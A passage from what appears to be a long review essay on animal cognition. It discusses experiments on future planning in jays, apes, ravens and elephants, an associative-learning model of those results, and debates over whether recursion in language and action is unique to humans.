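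The rats come a little closer because they give up a goal, but they do so because the illness has taken away their desire for the pellets, whereas O'Brien's child still wants the apple when she decides to leave it. To look for this in a chimpanzee, researchers would have to change whether it ought to act on a desire without changing the desire itself. They might, for instance, find a way to show a hungry chimpanzee that some food belongs to another, then leave it alone with the food and with nobody to punish it. The chimpanzee would also need never to have been punished for ignoring that kind of ownership, since otherwise earlier punishments might explain why it left the food.

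## Whether animals plan for future needs: experiments on jays, apes, ravens and elephants

The chimpanzees that chose between boxes wanted food they could have within seconds. People also prepare for things they don't want yet. A woman who has just eaten a large dinner may buy bread for breakfast on her way home. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, is that other animals cannot anticipate a future event and act appropriately if it involves a need they do not have now (Zentall, 2025, *Episodic memory in animals?*). A bear that eats heavily before winter is not a counterexample if it eats because it is already hungry in autumn.

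In 1997 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis made the related claim that only humans are capable of mental time travel. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, define this as the ability to project oneself backwards to re-experience past events and forwards to pre-experience possible future ones. An animal might store food for tomorrow's hunger without picturing itself eating it. That would refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but mental time travel could still be uniquely human.

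Animals cannot tell us what they imagine, so researchers look for behaviour that would be hard to explain without foresight. The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a "spoon test", in which someone must recall a particular past episode, imagine a future one, and prepare now for a need that will arise in a different place. For example, a man who had no spoon for his yoghurt on last week's train would pass if he packed one today for his next journey.

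### Breakfast for scrub-jays

Scrub-jays, members of the crow family, cache food, meaning they hide it and come back for it later. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether they would cache food for the next morning. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. For six days each jay spent each morning in one of two compartments. It got breakfast in one and no food for two hours in the other. It could eat freely for the rest of the day. On the sixth evening it had its only chance to cache food in both compartments.

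Pendleton and Clayton report that the eight jays cached an average of about 16 items in the compartment without breakfast and about 5 in the other (p = 0.02). In a second experiment, both compartments offered breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other always had kibble. The jays tended to cache in each compartment the food it did not offer at breakfast.

The best feature of this design is that the jays cached food on only one evening. In other experiments, jays cached and recovered food several times, so when they found a useful cache, they might have remembered what they had done to make it and done the same again. Raby's jays had never recovered anything from these compartments, so no earlier success could have taught them where to cache.

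The jays might still have had no thought of the next morning. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays tend to cache a food in places where they have not found it before. This habit, which Amodio and colleagues call compensatory caching, would spread supplies widely and protect them from a thief that raids one place. Wild American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them. A jay with this habit would store food in the compartment where it had been given no breakfast because it had found that compartment empty before, whatever it expected the next morning.

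To separate the two explanations, Amodio and colleagues had Eurasian jays visit three compartments in rotation and gave them food on alternate days. Suppose a jay finds food in compartment A on day one, none in B on day two, food in C on day three, and so on for nine days. It will have found food twice in A, once in B and twice in C. If it compensates for past scarcity, it should cache most in B. But if it is planning for the next day, it should cache most in A, where it can expect to find nothing to eat on day ten.

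The jays showed neither planning nor compensatory caching. In the second of two experiments, which six birds completed, the best explanation was that they spread their caches evenly. The researchers put its probability at 0.72, against 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. This counts less against planning than the figures suggest, because the jays had to keep track of two overlapping cycles, and acorns are unlikely to come and go every other day in the wild. The birds also belonged to a different species from Raby's. Even so, the breakfast experiment still rests on eight birds, and nobody has ruled out a simpler explanation for its results.

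It is also unclear whether Raby's jays were preparing for a need they did not have at the time. They had been able to eat all day, so they were probably not very hungry when they cached. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports Suddendorf and Corballis's objection that the jays did not prefer to store food that would become more desirable later. Other researchers have tested this more directly by letting jays eat so much of one food that they temporarily lose interest in it. The jays still cached that food if it was the one they would lack later. But they cached on several occasions, so from the second onwards they could have been repeating what had worked.

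*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of this research, nevertheless calls such results clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. It also reports that Canada jays, unlike scrub-jays, did not cache food for the next morning's breakfast, and that squirrel monkeys have prepared for a need they did not yet have, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed. Even one species that can prepare for a future need would seriously weaken the hypothesis, but at present the evidence against it comes mostly from birds that evolved to hide food.

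### Apes that saved their tools

Apes do not cache food, so if they prepare for the future they are probably not relying on an instinct like the jays'. Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested bonobos and orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use*. According to Scientific American, they first trained five of each to use a tool to get a fruit treat out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let the ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape then had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, now unblocked. It could get the treat only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

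The apes chose a suitable tool and kept it for later use more often than they would have by chance, and did so again when they had to wait fourteen hours. In a third experiment, with a different tool, they succeeded even though they couldn't see the apparatus when they chose. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the precursors of human planning had evolved in great apes.

This is evidence of foresight, but it doesn't really test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. An orangutan that likes fruit presumably already wants it when it picks up the tool, so it can prepare to get fruit an hour later without anticipating any change in what it wants.

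Chimpanzees have done worse in a similar task that used tokens instead of tools. In *Bonobos and orangutans, but not chimpanzees, flexibly plan for the future*, Bourjade, Call and colleagues (2014) let apes save objects that they could later exchange with a person for food. Only the bonobos and orangutans succeeded.

### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Ravens cache food, but they do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore tested five hand-raised ravens on planning for tool use and bartering (*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, 2017). Only four birds took part in each task, because one male was afraid of the apparatus and one female had not been trained to barter.

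In the tool task, a raven learned in five trials that a certain stone would release food from an apparatus and that other objects would not. The next day it saw the apparatus with food inside but had no stone, and the experimenters then removed the apparatus. An hour later, in a different place, the raven could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The experimenters brought the apparatus back fifteen minutes later. In the bartering task, the raven learned in 35 trials to exchange a bottle cap for food. It later chose from a tray held by someone who had never bartered with it, and the person who did barter came after the delay.

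Kabadayi and Osvath ran four experiments. The second had a much longer delay, and the last two added to the tray a small piece of food that the raven could have at once if it gave up the tool or token.

| Experiment | Delay | Food on the tray | Stone | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | Chosen 50 times out of 56, used 43 times | Chosen 143 times out of 144, exchanged 111 times |
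| 2 | 17 hours | No | Chosen 17 times out of 18, used 16 times | Chosen 24 times out of 24, exchanged 23 times |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | Chosen 31 times out of 42 | Chosen 41 times out of 56 |
| 4 | None | Yes | Chosen 42 times out of 42 | Chosen 56 times out of 56 |

One raven lowered the first figure for the stone by working out, on her ninth trial, how to open the apparatus without it.

The third experiment tested self-control as well as foresight. When the tray held no useful object, the ravens always took the small piece of food, so they clearly wanted it. When the tray also held a stone or bottle cap, they passed up the food about three times in four. In the fourth experiment, they could use the object straight away, and they never took the food. Kabadayi and Osvath inferred that the ravens took the delay into account, because a raven that simply liked bottle caps should have chosen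 them equally often in both experiments.

The researchers also emphasise the first trials, in which a raven could not yet have learned that saving an object leads to a reward. The five ravens had eight first trials across both tasks. They chose the right object in all eight and used it successfully in six.

### How a tube can become valuable

A raven might choose the stone because it expects the apparatus to return, or because using stones has led to food and made them attractive. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) tested whether the second explanation would be enough. It simulated the experiments on apes and ravens with a model of associative learning, which stores the results of past experience but cannot represent a future event.

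The simulated animal has two kinds of memory. The first, *v*, is the value of responding to a stimulus in a certain way, such as taking a tube when it sees one. The second, *w*, is the value a stimulus has acquired by leading to good things. Animal trainers rely on *w* when they sound a clicker before giving a rabbit food, and after a while the rabbit will do things just to hear the click. A third quantity, *u*, is a stimulus's inborn value, which is high for food and zero for a click.

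Suppose the animal perceives stimulus S, responds with behaviour B, and then perceives a new stimulus S′. It updates both memories:

change in *v*(S→B) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *v*(S→B)]

change in *w*(S) = α × [*u*(S′) + *w*(S′) − *w*(S)]

The brackets contain the difference between the value of what the animal got and the value it had stored. The learning rate, α, determines how much of that difference it learns from one experience. When the animal has several options, it chooses between them by this rule:

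probability of B = exp(β × *v*(S→B)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × *v*) over all the options

If β is zero, the animal chooses at random. If β is large, it nearly always does whatever has the highest stored value.

The chain of events for the apes is seeing the tube, taking it, seeing the apparatus, using the tube and getting the reward. Lind started every *v* at 1 and set α to 0.2, β to 1 and the inborn value of the reward to 6. The calculations below start both *w* values at 0 and leave out a small penalty that Lind attached to each behaviour.

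On the first run, the ape takes the tube and arrives at the apparatus, which has no value yet. The value of taking the tube changes by 0.2 × (0 + 0 − 1) = −0.2, from 1 to 0.8. The ape then uses the tube and gets the reward. The value of using the tube changes by 0.2 × (6 + 0 − 1) = 1, from 1 to 2, and the value of the apparatus changes by 0.2 × (6 + 0 − 0) = 1.2, from 0 to 1.2.

On the second run, taking the tube leads to an apparatus that is now worth 1.2. This raises the value of taking the tube by 0.2 × (0 + 1.2 − 0.8) = 0.08, to 0.88. The value keeps rising on later runs.

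| After | Using the tube (*v*) | Apparatus (*w*) | Taking the tube (*v*) | Tube (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 runs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 run | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 runs | 2.8 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 3 runs | 3.44 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| 10 runs | 5.46 | 5.36 | 3.85 | 3.75 |

Value has spread backwards from the reward to the apparatus, and from the apparatus to taking the tube. Suppose the ape now has to choose between the tube and three other objects that it still values at 1. By the choice rule, it would take the tube about 28 per cent of the time after three runs, which is barely better than chance, and about 85 per cent of the time after ten. It would be taking the tube only because that action has the highest stored value, even though it would look as if it were preparing to return to the apparatus.

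Without the *w* values, the value of taking the tube falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64 and on towards zero, because taking it never leads directly to a reward. When Lind ran the simulations without *w*, the animals failed to learn which object to choose. Researchers who rule out associative learning on the grounds that it cannot account for behaviour aimed beyond the next reward have usually considered only the simpler kind without *w*.

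### What the model explains

The full model reproduces much of what the experiments found. The simulated ravens do better than the simulated apes, as the real ones did, because they had more practice beforehand and had learned that the other objects were useless. The model also explains the ravens' success on their first trials, before they could have learned from the tests, because the stone and bottle cap had already gained value in training. The 17-hour delay makes little difference, since ravens remember overnight what they can do with a bottle cap.

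The model can also account for self-control. Lind gave the small piece of food a value of 2, and an object that reliably leads to a reward worth 6 soon becomes worth more than the food. The simulated ravens also did better in the fourth experiment than in the third, because each correct choice now brought an immediate reward. Kabadayi and Osvath had taken the same difference in real ravens as a sign that the birds were sensitive to time. But the fourth experiment was also the last, so the real ravens had had the most practice by then.

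Lind's model fits some results less well. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, perhaps because Lind ignored everything the real birds had learned in years of living with people. The model also overstates the ravens' self-control in the bartering task, where the simulated birds hardly ever took the small piece of food, while the real ones took it about a quarter of the time in the third experiment.

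Mulcahy and Call designed the apes' fourth experiment to rule out associative learning. Apes that brought back the right tool got a reward without having to use it. If apes were only learning to associate carrying the tool with a reward, they should have done about as well as those in the earlier experiments. Two new apes returned with the right tool on just 2 of 16 occasions, fewer than in Lind's simulation. Mulcahy and Call took this as support for planning. Lind replied that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in this experiment, and so harder to learn. With so few apes, it is difficult to choose between these explanations.

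Lind's model does not cover the jays because it cannot represent changes in hunger. In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) built a model that covers them by combining hunger with associative memories of where and when a bird cached each food.

Lind concluded only that nobody can rule out associative learning in these studies. This seems right, because a model can behave like a raven without working like one. But Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures outside one's "current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no natural predisposition. Lind's simulated animals meet that definition, although they cannot imagine anything. So either planning does not require foresight, or the definition is too weak.

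Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, denies that the raven experiments demonstrate planning at all, and asks for experiments that explicitly test other explanations. One improvement would be to stop rewarding the animals during the tests, as researchers do with rats that press levers for food they no longer want. Another would be to teach a raven to use two tools, each of which gets an equally good reward from a different machine, and then show it which machine will be available later. The raven could not choose between the tools by their stored value, because both would have the same value, but it might still choose correctly through a simple association between each tool and its machine.

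### The forked tube

People often prepare for more than one possibility, as when a walker packs both sun cream and a raincoat. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested this kind of preparation with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a reward in at the top, and it comes out of one of two openings at the bottom. The only way to be sure of catching it is to put a hand under each opening.

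Four-year-old children covered both openings on their first trial and kept doing so, whereas two-year-olds and great apes mostly covered one and so caught the reward about half the time. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans covered both openings at first. Three of these apes did so later, including a chimpanzee that covered both in 34 of 84 trials. First trials matter because, over repeated trials, an animal may cover both openings by accident, catch the reward and do it again without considering where the reward might fall.

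Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, tested chimpanzees with two parallel tubes to see whether the apes had understood the tube but found it awkward to use both hands. According to Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, the chimpanzees covered both openings in 24.4 per cent of trials when a reward was going to fall from each, but in only 3.4 per cent when one reward might fall from either. Using both hands was evidently difficult, since they seldom did it even for two rewards, but that difficulty doesn't fully explain why they did it much less often when they had to allow for uncertainty.

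A child or an ape might also realise that the reward could come out on either side but not think to cover both. Turan-Kucuk and Kibbe (2024) point out that preparing for several possible outcomes requires thinking of the possible actions as well as the possible events. When they showed three-year-olds both strategies beforehand, the children covered both openings about as often as four-year-olds.

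### Chimpanzees and falling stones

Jan Engelmann and colleagues applied the same idea to chimpanzees in 2023. They first taught the chimpanzees to steady two platforms at once, each with food on it. Then they dropped a stone through a tube. The stone would tip the platform it hit, losing the food, unless the chimpanzee was holding that platform. The chimpanzees held both platforms in 72 per cent of trials when the tube was forked and the stone could hit either one, compared with 49 per cent when the tube was straight and only one platform was at risk.

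Redshaw and Suddendorf object that steadying both platforms shows little understanding if chimpanzees do it half the time when they have no reason to. On the first trial, 8 of 16 chimpanzees steadied both platforms under the forked tube, and 7 of 16 did so under the straight one. The forked tube also had an opening above each piece of food, which may have drawn attention to both pieces. A chimpanzee could have steadied both platforms because it wanted both pieces of food, without thinking that the stone would hit one or the other.

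In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) accept that the second opening is a problem, but answer that an earlier experiment did not have this problem. In that experiment, chimpanzees could pull two ropes to reach two boxes, and they pulled both more often when they did not know which box held the food. They stopped searching once they had found it, which suggests that they were not simply after both boxes. However, the food was already in one of the boxes, so this result concerns uncertainty about the present, not the future. Engelmann and colleagues also report that chimpanzees failed another test that required them to distinguish a place that must contain a reward from one that only might.

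A later forked-tube experiment had a more favourable result. In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, more than half of the chimpanzees covered both openings on their own, although the researchers had expected them to do better in pairs, with each covering one opening. Hope and colleagues add that four of the 21 did so on their first trial, and that three did so in all 18 trials. This is much closer to what four-year-olds do than anything in the earlier studies. It is now hard to maintain that only humans can prepare for two possible outcomes, although most chimpanzees still don't do it at the first attempt.

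### Nammei's trunk

Hope and colleagues dropped pieces of apple or sugar cane down a forked tube for twelve Asian elephants in Thailand, aged from 4 to 58. An elephant can cover both openings at the bottom by putting the tip of its trunk under one and bending the rest into a scoop under the other. Most of the elephants had about 180 trials alone and 180 with a partner beside them.

Eight of the twelve elephants covered both openings at least once, but only one, a sixteen-year-old called Nammei, did so with any consistency. She first did it after 205 trials. In the 192 trials she had alone from then on, she covered both openings 89 times, including 28 in a row, and got the food 61.5 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the 50 per cent expected from covering one. The researchers describe her as "relatively" consistent, which is fair because she still covered only one opening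 in more than half of those trials.

The researchers think Nammei probably learned by trial and error. She already tended to curl her trunk when she covered the left opening. She first covered both openings during a session with her partner, while standing to the right of the tube, where the same curl happened to reach the other side. Trial and error fits the long delay before she covered both much better than sudden insight does.

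The other elephants' failure is weak evidence that they could not foresee both outcomes. The scoop was unreliable, and even Nammei caught only 20 of the 42 pieces that fell into it. An animal weighing about three tonnes may also have little motivation to work harder for a few more pieces of apple. The elephants switched sides less often as the trials went on. They may have realised that they could not predict where the food would fall, in which case staying on one side was as good as any other strategy that used one opening at a time. They may equally have settled on the side they thought had yielded the most food.

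In pairs, the elephants got the food in 60.1 per cent of trials, but they covered both openings in only 35 per cent. They were probably competing more than cooperating. On 22 occasions Nammei tried to cover both openings, but her partner's trunk got in the way.

### Keeping to a choice

All these experiments concern foresight, and the third raven experiment also tests self-control. None tests planning in the sense that matters to Bratman, which is commitment. The jays cached food on one evening and had nothing further to decide. The elephants chose an opening a few seconds before the food fell.

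The apes and ravens come closest to sticking to a plan, because they had to keep an object for hours before they could use it. But a raven that held on to a bottle cap for 17 hours could have kept it because it still valued the cap, as it did when choosing it. The experimenters had taken the tray away, so the raven had no other options for its earlier choice to rule out.

A test of commitment in ravens would need an equally good alternative, as it would for chimpanzees on their way to a fig tree. Halfway through the wait, experimenters could offer the raven a stone that would bring an equally good reward just as soon, and see whether it kept the bottle cap. They would also need to check that ravens don't just keep whatever they are holding, for instance by giving some birds a bottle cap they had not chosen.

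## Whether recursive language is unique to human beings

A raven that meant to barter tomorrow could not tell anyone, whereas the woman who is going to Edinburgh can tell her sister that she will arrive on Friday. The sister can tell a neighbour that the woman said she would arrive on Friday, and the neighbour can tell her husband that the sister said the woman said so. Each report contains the one before it, and English grammar sets no limit on how many reports can be nested in this way.

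Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, proposed that recursion is the one part of language that only human beings have. Recursion is a rule that applies to its own output, so that structures can go inside structures of the same kind without a fixed limit. They distinguished language in a broad sense, which includes making and hearing sounds and having thoughts to express, from language in a narrow sense, the system in the mind that builds sentences. On their hypothesis, the narrow system consists of little more than recursion. They suspected that other animals share most or all of the other abilities that language draws on. For example, scientists thought that only people hear speech sounds as falling into sharp categories until experiments found that chinchillas do too.

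Recursion gives language a property called discrete infinity. A sentence can have six words or seven, but not six and a half. There is no longest sentence, because anyone can make a sentence longer by putting "Mary thinks that" in front of it.

This hypothesis about language would provide a criterion for human action only if no other animal has recursion and human action depends on it.

### How Merge builds a sentence

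Chomsky and his followers call the basic operation Merge. It takes two items and combines them into a set. Palazzolo (2025), in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, illustrates it with three words:

Merge(the, book) = {the, book}

Merge(bought, {the, book}) = {bought, {the, book}}

The second step makes the procedure recursive because it treats the result of the first step as a single item and combines it with something new. Further steps could produce longer sentences, such as "Mary thinks that Emma bought the book".

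Merge produces groups of words as well as strings of them, which explains why the same string can have two meanings. In "Emma saw the pirate with binoculars", Emma has the binoculars if "with binoculars" goes with "saw", and the pirate has them if it goes with "the pirate".

A sentence built like this has three properties that animal signals might have separately. It is compositional, because its meaning depends on what its words mean and how they are combined. It is also hierarchical, because some of its parts have parts of their own, and unbounded, because Merge could always add more. A set of five Russian dolls is hierarchical but lacks the other two properties, since it has no meaning and its nesting ends at the smallest doll.

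### Patterns that an animal could count

Many experiments on recursion use centre-embedding, which puts one structure in the middle of another of the same kind, as in "the mouse the cat chased ran". Here the cat chased and the mouse ran, so a listener has to keep the mouse in mind until the last word. If A stands for an animal and B for what it did, the pattern is A₁ A₂ B₂ B₁.

Fitch and Hauser tested whether cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys, could learn patterns of syllables spoken by a woman and a man. As *More than one way to see it* explains, the voices either alternated, as in ABAB, or came in matching blocks, as in AABB. Adult humans learned the block pattern quickly. The tamarins did not, although they learned the simpler alternating pattern, which required no matching. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch took this as a sign that tamarins have little ability to learn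 the kind of structure that every human language has.

The tamarins had no training and heard another species' sounds. In 2006 Timothy Gentner and colleagues trained starlings on patterns made from starling song, and the birds learned the block pattern, according to *Lessons learned in animal acoustic cognition through comparisons with humans*.

However, an animal doesn't need recursion to recognise AABB. Each animal in the sentence about the mouse goes with a particular verb, but no A in the experiments belonged with a particular B, so a starling could succeed by checking that there were as many Bs as As. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* calls this pattern the "counting grammar". Human adults may have passed in the same way, since later studies found that they did not notice when the As and Bs were wrongly paired. The tamarins' failure and the starlings' success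 are therefore weak evidence about recursion.

### Brackets on a screen

Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, solved this problem by using brackets, which come in pairs. They showed four brackets scattered on a touchscreen and taught their subjects to touch them in the order `{ ( ) }` or `{ [ ] }`. They then presented the two inner pairs together for the first time and rewarded any order. Subjects that had learned only which brackets come early and which come late should produce the crossed order `( [ ) ]` as often as the centre-embedded order `( [ ] )`, while subjects that had learned to nest one pair inside another should prefer the centre-embedded order.

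Liao, Brecht and colleagues gave the same task to two carrion crows (*Recursive sequence generation in crows*, 2022). The table shows both sets of results. About 8 per cent of responses would be centre-embedded by chance.

| Group | Test trials | Centre-embedded | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 240 | 224 (93%) | At most 16 |
| Tsimane' adults, from Bolivia | 251 | 157 (63%) | 56 |
| US children | 500 | 217 (43%) | 84 |
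| Monkeys at first | 180 | 47 (26%) | 50 |
| Monkeys after more training | 200 | 49 (25%) | 19 |
| Crows | 212 | 80 (38%) | 38 |

The Tsimane' adults could not read and had no formal mathematics, so people can nest brackets without having seen them at school. The three monkeys showed no preference for nesting at first. After practice with two more lists, two preferred it, and one went on to nest brackets she had never seen. The crows preferred nesting without this extra practice.

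The psychologists Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot think the crows could have done this by associative learning. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) sets out their explanation. Every closing bracket had a box around it, and crows never got a reward for pecking a boxed symbol early in a sequence. So a crow starts with one opening bracket, say `(`, and then pecks the other, `[`. It pecks `]` next because `]` always came straight after `[` in training. It has also learned not to peck anything twice, which leaves only `)`. The result is `( [ ] )`, although the crow has only linked each peck to the next. According to Scientific American, the 2020 study used the same boxes.

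Liao and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of associative explanation by testing crows with three pairs of brackets. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders are fully nested, but the crows produced one of them in 579 of 1,343 trials. The most useful trials combined pairs that had held the same position in two different training lists, such as two pairs that had both been on the outside and one that had been in the middle. None of these opening brackets had ever come immediately before its own closing bracket, so the crow had no learned link to follow. Lind and Jon-And think the associative account probably covers this experiment too, but they don't say how it would explain these trials.

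Memory for position might help to explain the crows' nested sequences. A crow that remembered only roughly when each bracket had come before would peck the two outer opening brackets, then the middle pair, then the two outer closing brackets. It would get the last two in the nested order half the time by chance. The crows nested all three pairs in 31 per cent of the trials that combined pairs in this way, so beating chance does not by itself show that they had grasped the structure. Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on position did not fit the crows' choices, but a crow could combine memory for position with learned links.

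A better test would be to train animals on two nested pairs and see whether they can nest three without further training. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) did this with human adults in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, and some extended the pattern to longer sequences. But the adults found nested sequences harder to learn than crossed ones. Their response times suggested that they remembered the opening items in order and searched the list from the beginning for each match. This differs from a common textbook comparison of the memory that nesting requires to a stack of plates, in which the last plate added is the first removed.

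So people may not nest symbols on a screen the way linguists imagine them nesting clauses. Also, in "the mouse the cat chased ran", the inner clause identifies which mouse ran, but an inner pair of brackets adds no information about the outer pair. Even if the crows did learn to nest brackets, then, they did not learn anything much like grammar.

### Recursion without embedding

According to Smithsonian Magazine, Chomsky was not convinced that either bracket study showed that animals understand recursion. Watumull, Hauser and colleagues had already objected to this line of research in *On recursion* (2014), arguing that centre-embedding was not what the 2002 hypothesis meant by recursion. On their view, recursion is a property of the rule that produces a sequence, not of the sequence. A program for calculating pi determines every digit, even if the screen has room for only three. An animal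 could also produce a nested sequence without a recursive rule, as Rey and Fagot think the crows did.

Watumull and colleagues say that an animal would have to do three things without special training to challenge the hypothesis:

1. It must produce new combinations by following a procedure, and not by retrieving them from a memorised or inborn list.
2. It must use its results as the starting point for further steps, and so build structures that have parts. An ant that finds its way home by adding up its movements carries each result forward, but the sum of two movements is only another movement.
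3. It must be able to go on without limit, for instance by counting past the numbers it has learned.

Watumull and colleagues have a point about centre-embedding, but the 2002 paper had used the tamarins' failure to support its case. If failing to learn the block pattern was evidence for the hypothesis, one might expect success to be evidence against it. They can answer that the ability to learn such patterns is necessary for recursion but not sufficient, so an animal that fails probably lacks recursion, but one that succeeds may lack it too. This is consistent, but it means no animal could have refuted the hypothesis by learning these patterns.

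Palazzolo objects to the third requirement. People lose track of a sentence after a few levels of nesting. Chomsky's followers attribute this to limits on memory and attention, and say the underlying ability is unlimited. But when an animal stops after two or three levels, they conclude that it lacks the unlimited ability. Palazzolo thinks this is unfair, because it judges animals by what they do and people by what they could do in principle.

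Giving both people and animals more help could make the comparison fairer. Watumull and colleagues point out that people can handle more complicated sentences when they have more time and something to write on, without learning new grammar. If an animal has an unlimited ability but its memory restricts how much of it the animal can use, the animal should also improve when it has help with remembering.

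Research on numbers offers the best evidence of a real difference. Chimpanzees have learned to match the numerals up to nine to numbers of objects, but it took them thousands of trials and often years, and each new numeral took as long as the last. Children who have learned the meanings of the first few number words suddenly grasp, at about three and a half, how the rest work. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch acknowledge that the children and chimpanzees were taught differently. Children usually learn to recite the numbers before learning what they mean, whereas the chimpanzees learned the meanings one at a time.

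### Calls that animals combine

Some wild animals combine calls without training. Japanese tits make an "ABC" call when they notice danger, and other tits look around. They make a "D" call to bring other tits closer. When a predator threatens the nest, a tit calls "ABC-D", and the others approach while looking around. Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues argue that this call is compositional, because the birds respond to both parts and respond less when the order is reversed. The birds also responded normally when the researchers replaced the "D" with the equivalent call of another species, the willow tit, so they probably don't hear "ABC-D" as a single fixed signal.

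Johan Bolhuis and colleagues deny that the tits' call combinations are comparable to human syntax. They point out that the tits don't seem to make longer sequences, or to combine a food call with the "D" call to invite others to eat. Simon Townsend and colleagues reply that some human phrases are just as limited. They think "duck and cover" has no hierarchical structure either, yet it seems to be syntax.

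Philippe Schlenker and colleagues raise a more basic doubt: the tit may be sending two separate messages, like someone who shouts "Fire!" and then "Help!" In 2022 Suzuki and Yui Matsumoto played "ABC" from one loudspeaker and "D" from another about ten metres away. The birds did not respond as they did when both parts came from the same loudspeaker, which is good evidence that they treat "ABC-D" as one message with two parts. But combining two parts requires at most one use of Merge, and Merge is recursive only when it applies to its own result.

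Rules about the order of sounds are common in animal song, but they need not affect meaning. *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* notes that most of the bird species tested can tell when a song breaks these rules, but finds little evidence that changing the order changes the meaning.

In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported "extensive compositionality" in the calls of bonobos, which are much more closely related to us than tits are. If the finding is right, it would be much harder to claim that only people combine meaningful signals, but it would not show that bonobos put one combination inside another.

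Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to understand some spoken English, could tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", so he paid attention to word order. But the linguist Robert Truswell found that he struggled with requests such as "Fetch the tomato and the oil", in which the listener has to treat "the tomato and the oil" as one group.

The strongest claim about recursion in wild apes concerns rhythm. Adriano Lameira and colleagues had found that male orangutans in Borneo produce long calls made of evenly spaced pulses, some of which divide into evenly spaced smaller pulses. In *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, De Gregorio, Gamba and Lameira (2025) looked for the same nested rhythm in the alarm calls of seven females in Sumatra. To prompt the calls, a person crawled along the forest floor under a sheet with a tiger print or another pattern. In 14 recordings,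 the researchers found regular rhythms at three levels. Calls came about a quarter of a second apart, groups of calls about a second apart, and groups of those groups about nine seconds apart.

De Gregorio and colleagues conclude that apes use recursive operations, and that recursion probably evolved gradually in human ancestors. But a regular rhythm at several levels does not require recursion. A church clock that ticks every second, chimes every quarter of an hour and strikes every hour has such a rhythm, and it needs only a separate mechanism for each. The researchers also sorted the calls into levels by the length of the silences between them, which makes the gaps at each level more alike and may have made the calls seem more regular than they are. Even if the orangutans nest one rhythm inside another, nobody has shown that nesting changes what the call means.

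| Finding | Compositional? | Hierarchical? | Unbounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlings learn AABB | No | Not shown, since counting is enough | Not shown |
| Monkeys and crows nest brackets | No, brackets have no meaning here | Possibly, with two or three pairs | Not shown |
| Japanese tits call "ABC-D" | Probably | Not shown | Not shown |
| Bonobos combine calls | Yes, according to Berthet and colleagues | Not shown | Not shown |
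| Kanzi follows spoken requests | Yes, to some extent | Apparently not | Not shown |
| Orangutans give alarm calls | Not shown | Possibly, in rhythm | Not shown |

### Making coffee

Berwick and Chomsky think there can be no halfway stage between lacking Merge and having it, so they suppose it appeared suddenly, perhaps through a single mutation about 80,000 years ago. Palazzolo proposes that human syntax developed from bounded hierarchy, the ability to put parts inside larger parts up to some limit. She argues that an unlimited ability can grow out of a limited one. On some accounts, for example, children learn to count indefinitely by building on an ability to keep track of a few objects. She also thinks bounded hierarchy may have begun outside communication, and she looks for it in action, among other places.

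A woman making coffee grinds the beans, fills the machine with water and switches it on. Each of these is a goal within the larger goal of making coffee, and grinding the beans has its own smaller steps, such as opening the bag. Sometimes the steps are centre-embedded, with one step falling between two that belong together. Ferrigno and colleagues point out that to make a peanut butter sandwich, a person has to open the jar, scoop out the peanut butter and then close the jar.

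Psychologists used to explain such behaviour as a chain, in which each movement triggers the next. Karl Lashley argued in 1951 that people are too flexible for this explanation. The woman can skip grinding the beans if they are already ground, or answer the phone and then carry on where she left off. Palazzolo suggests that she can do this because the goal of making coffee stays active throughout.

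Chimpanzees show some of the same flexibility. When they fish for termites, they skip making a hole in the mound if there already is one, and they may stop to adjust their tool before continuing. In 2024 Elliot Howard-Spink and colleagues found that one action in a sequence of chimpanzee tool use could predict another much later, which is hard to explain if each action depends only on the one before.

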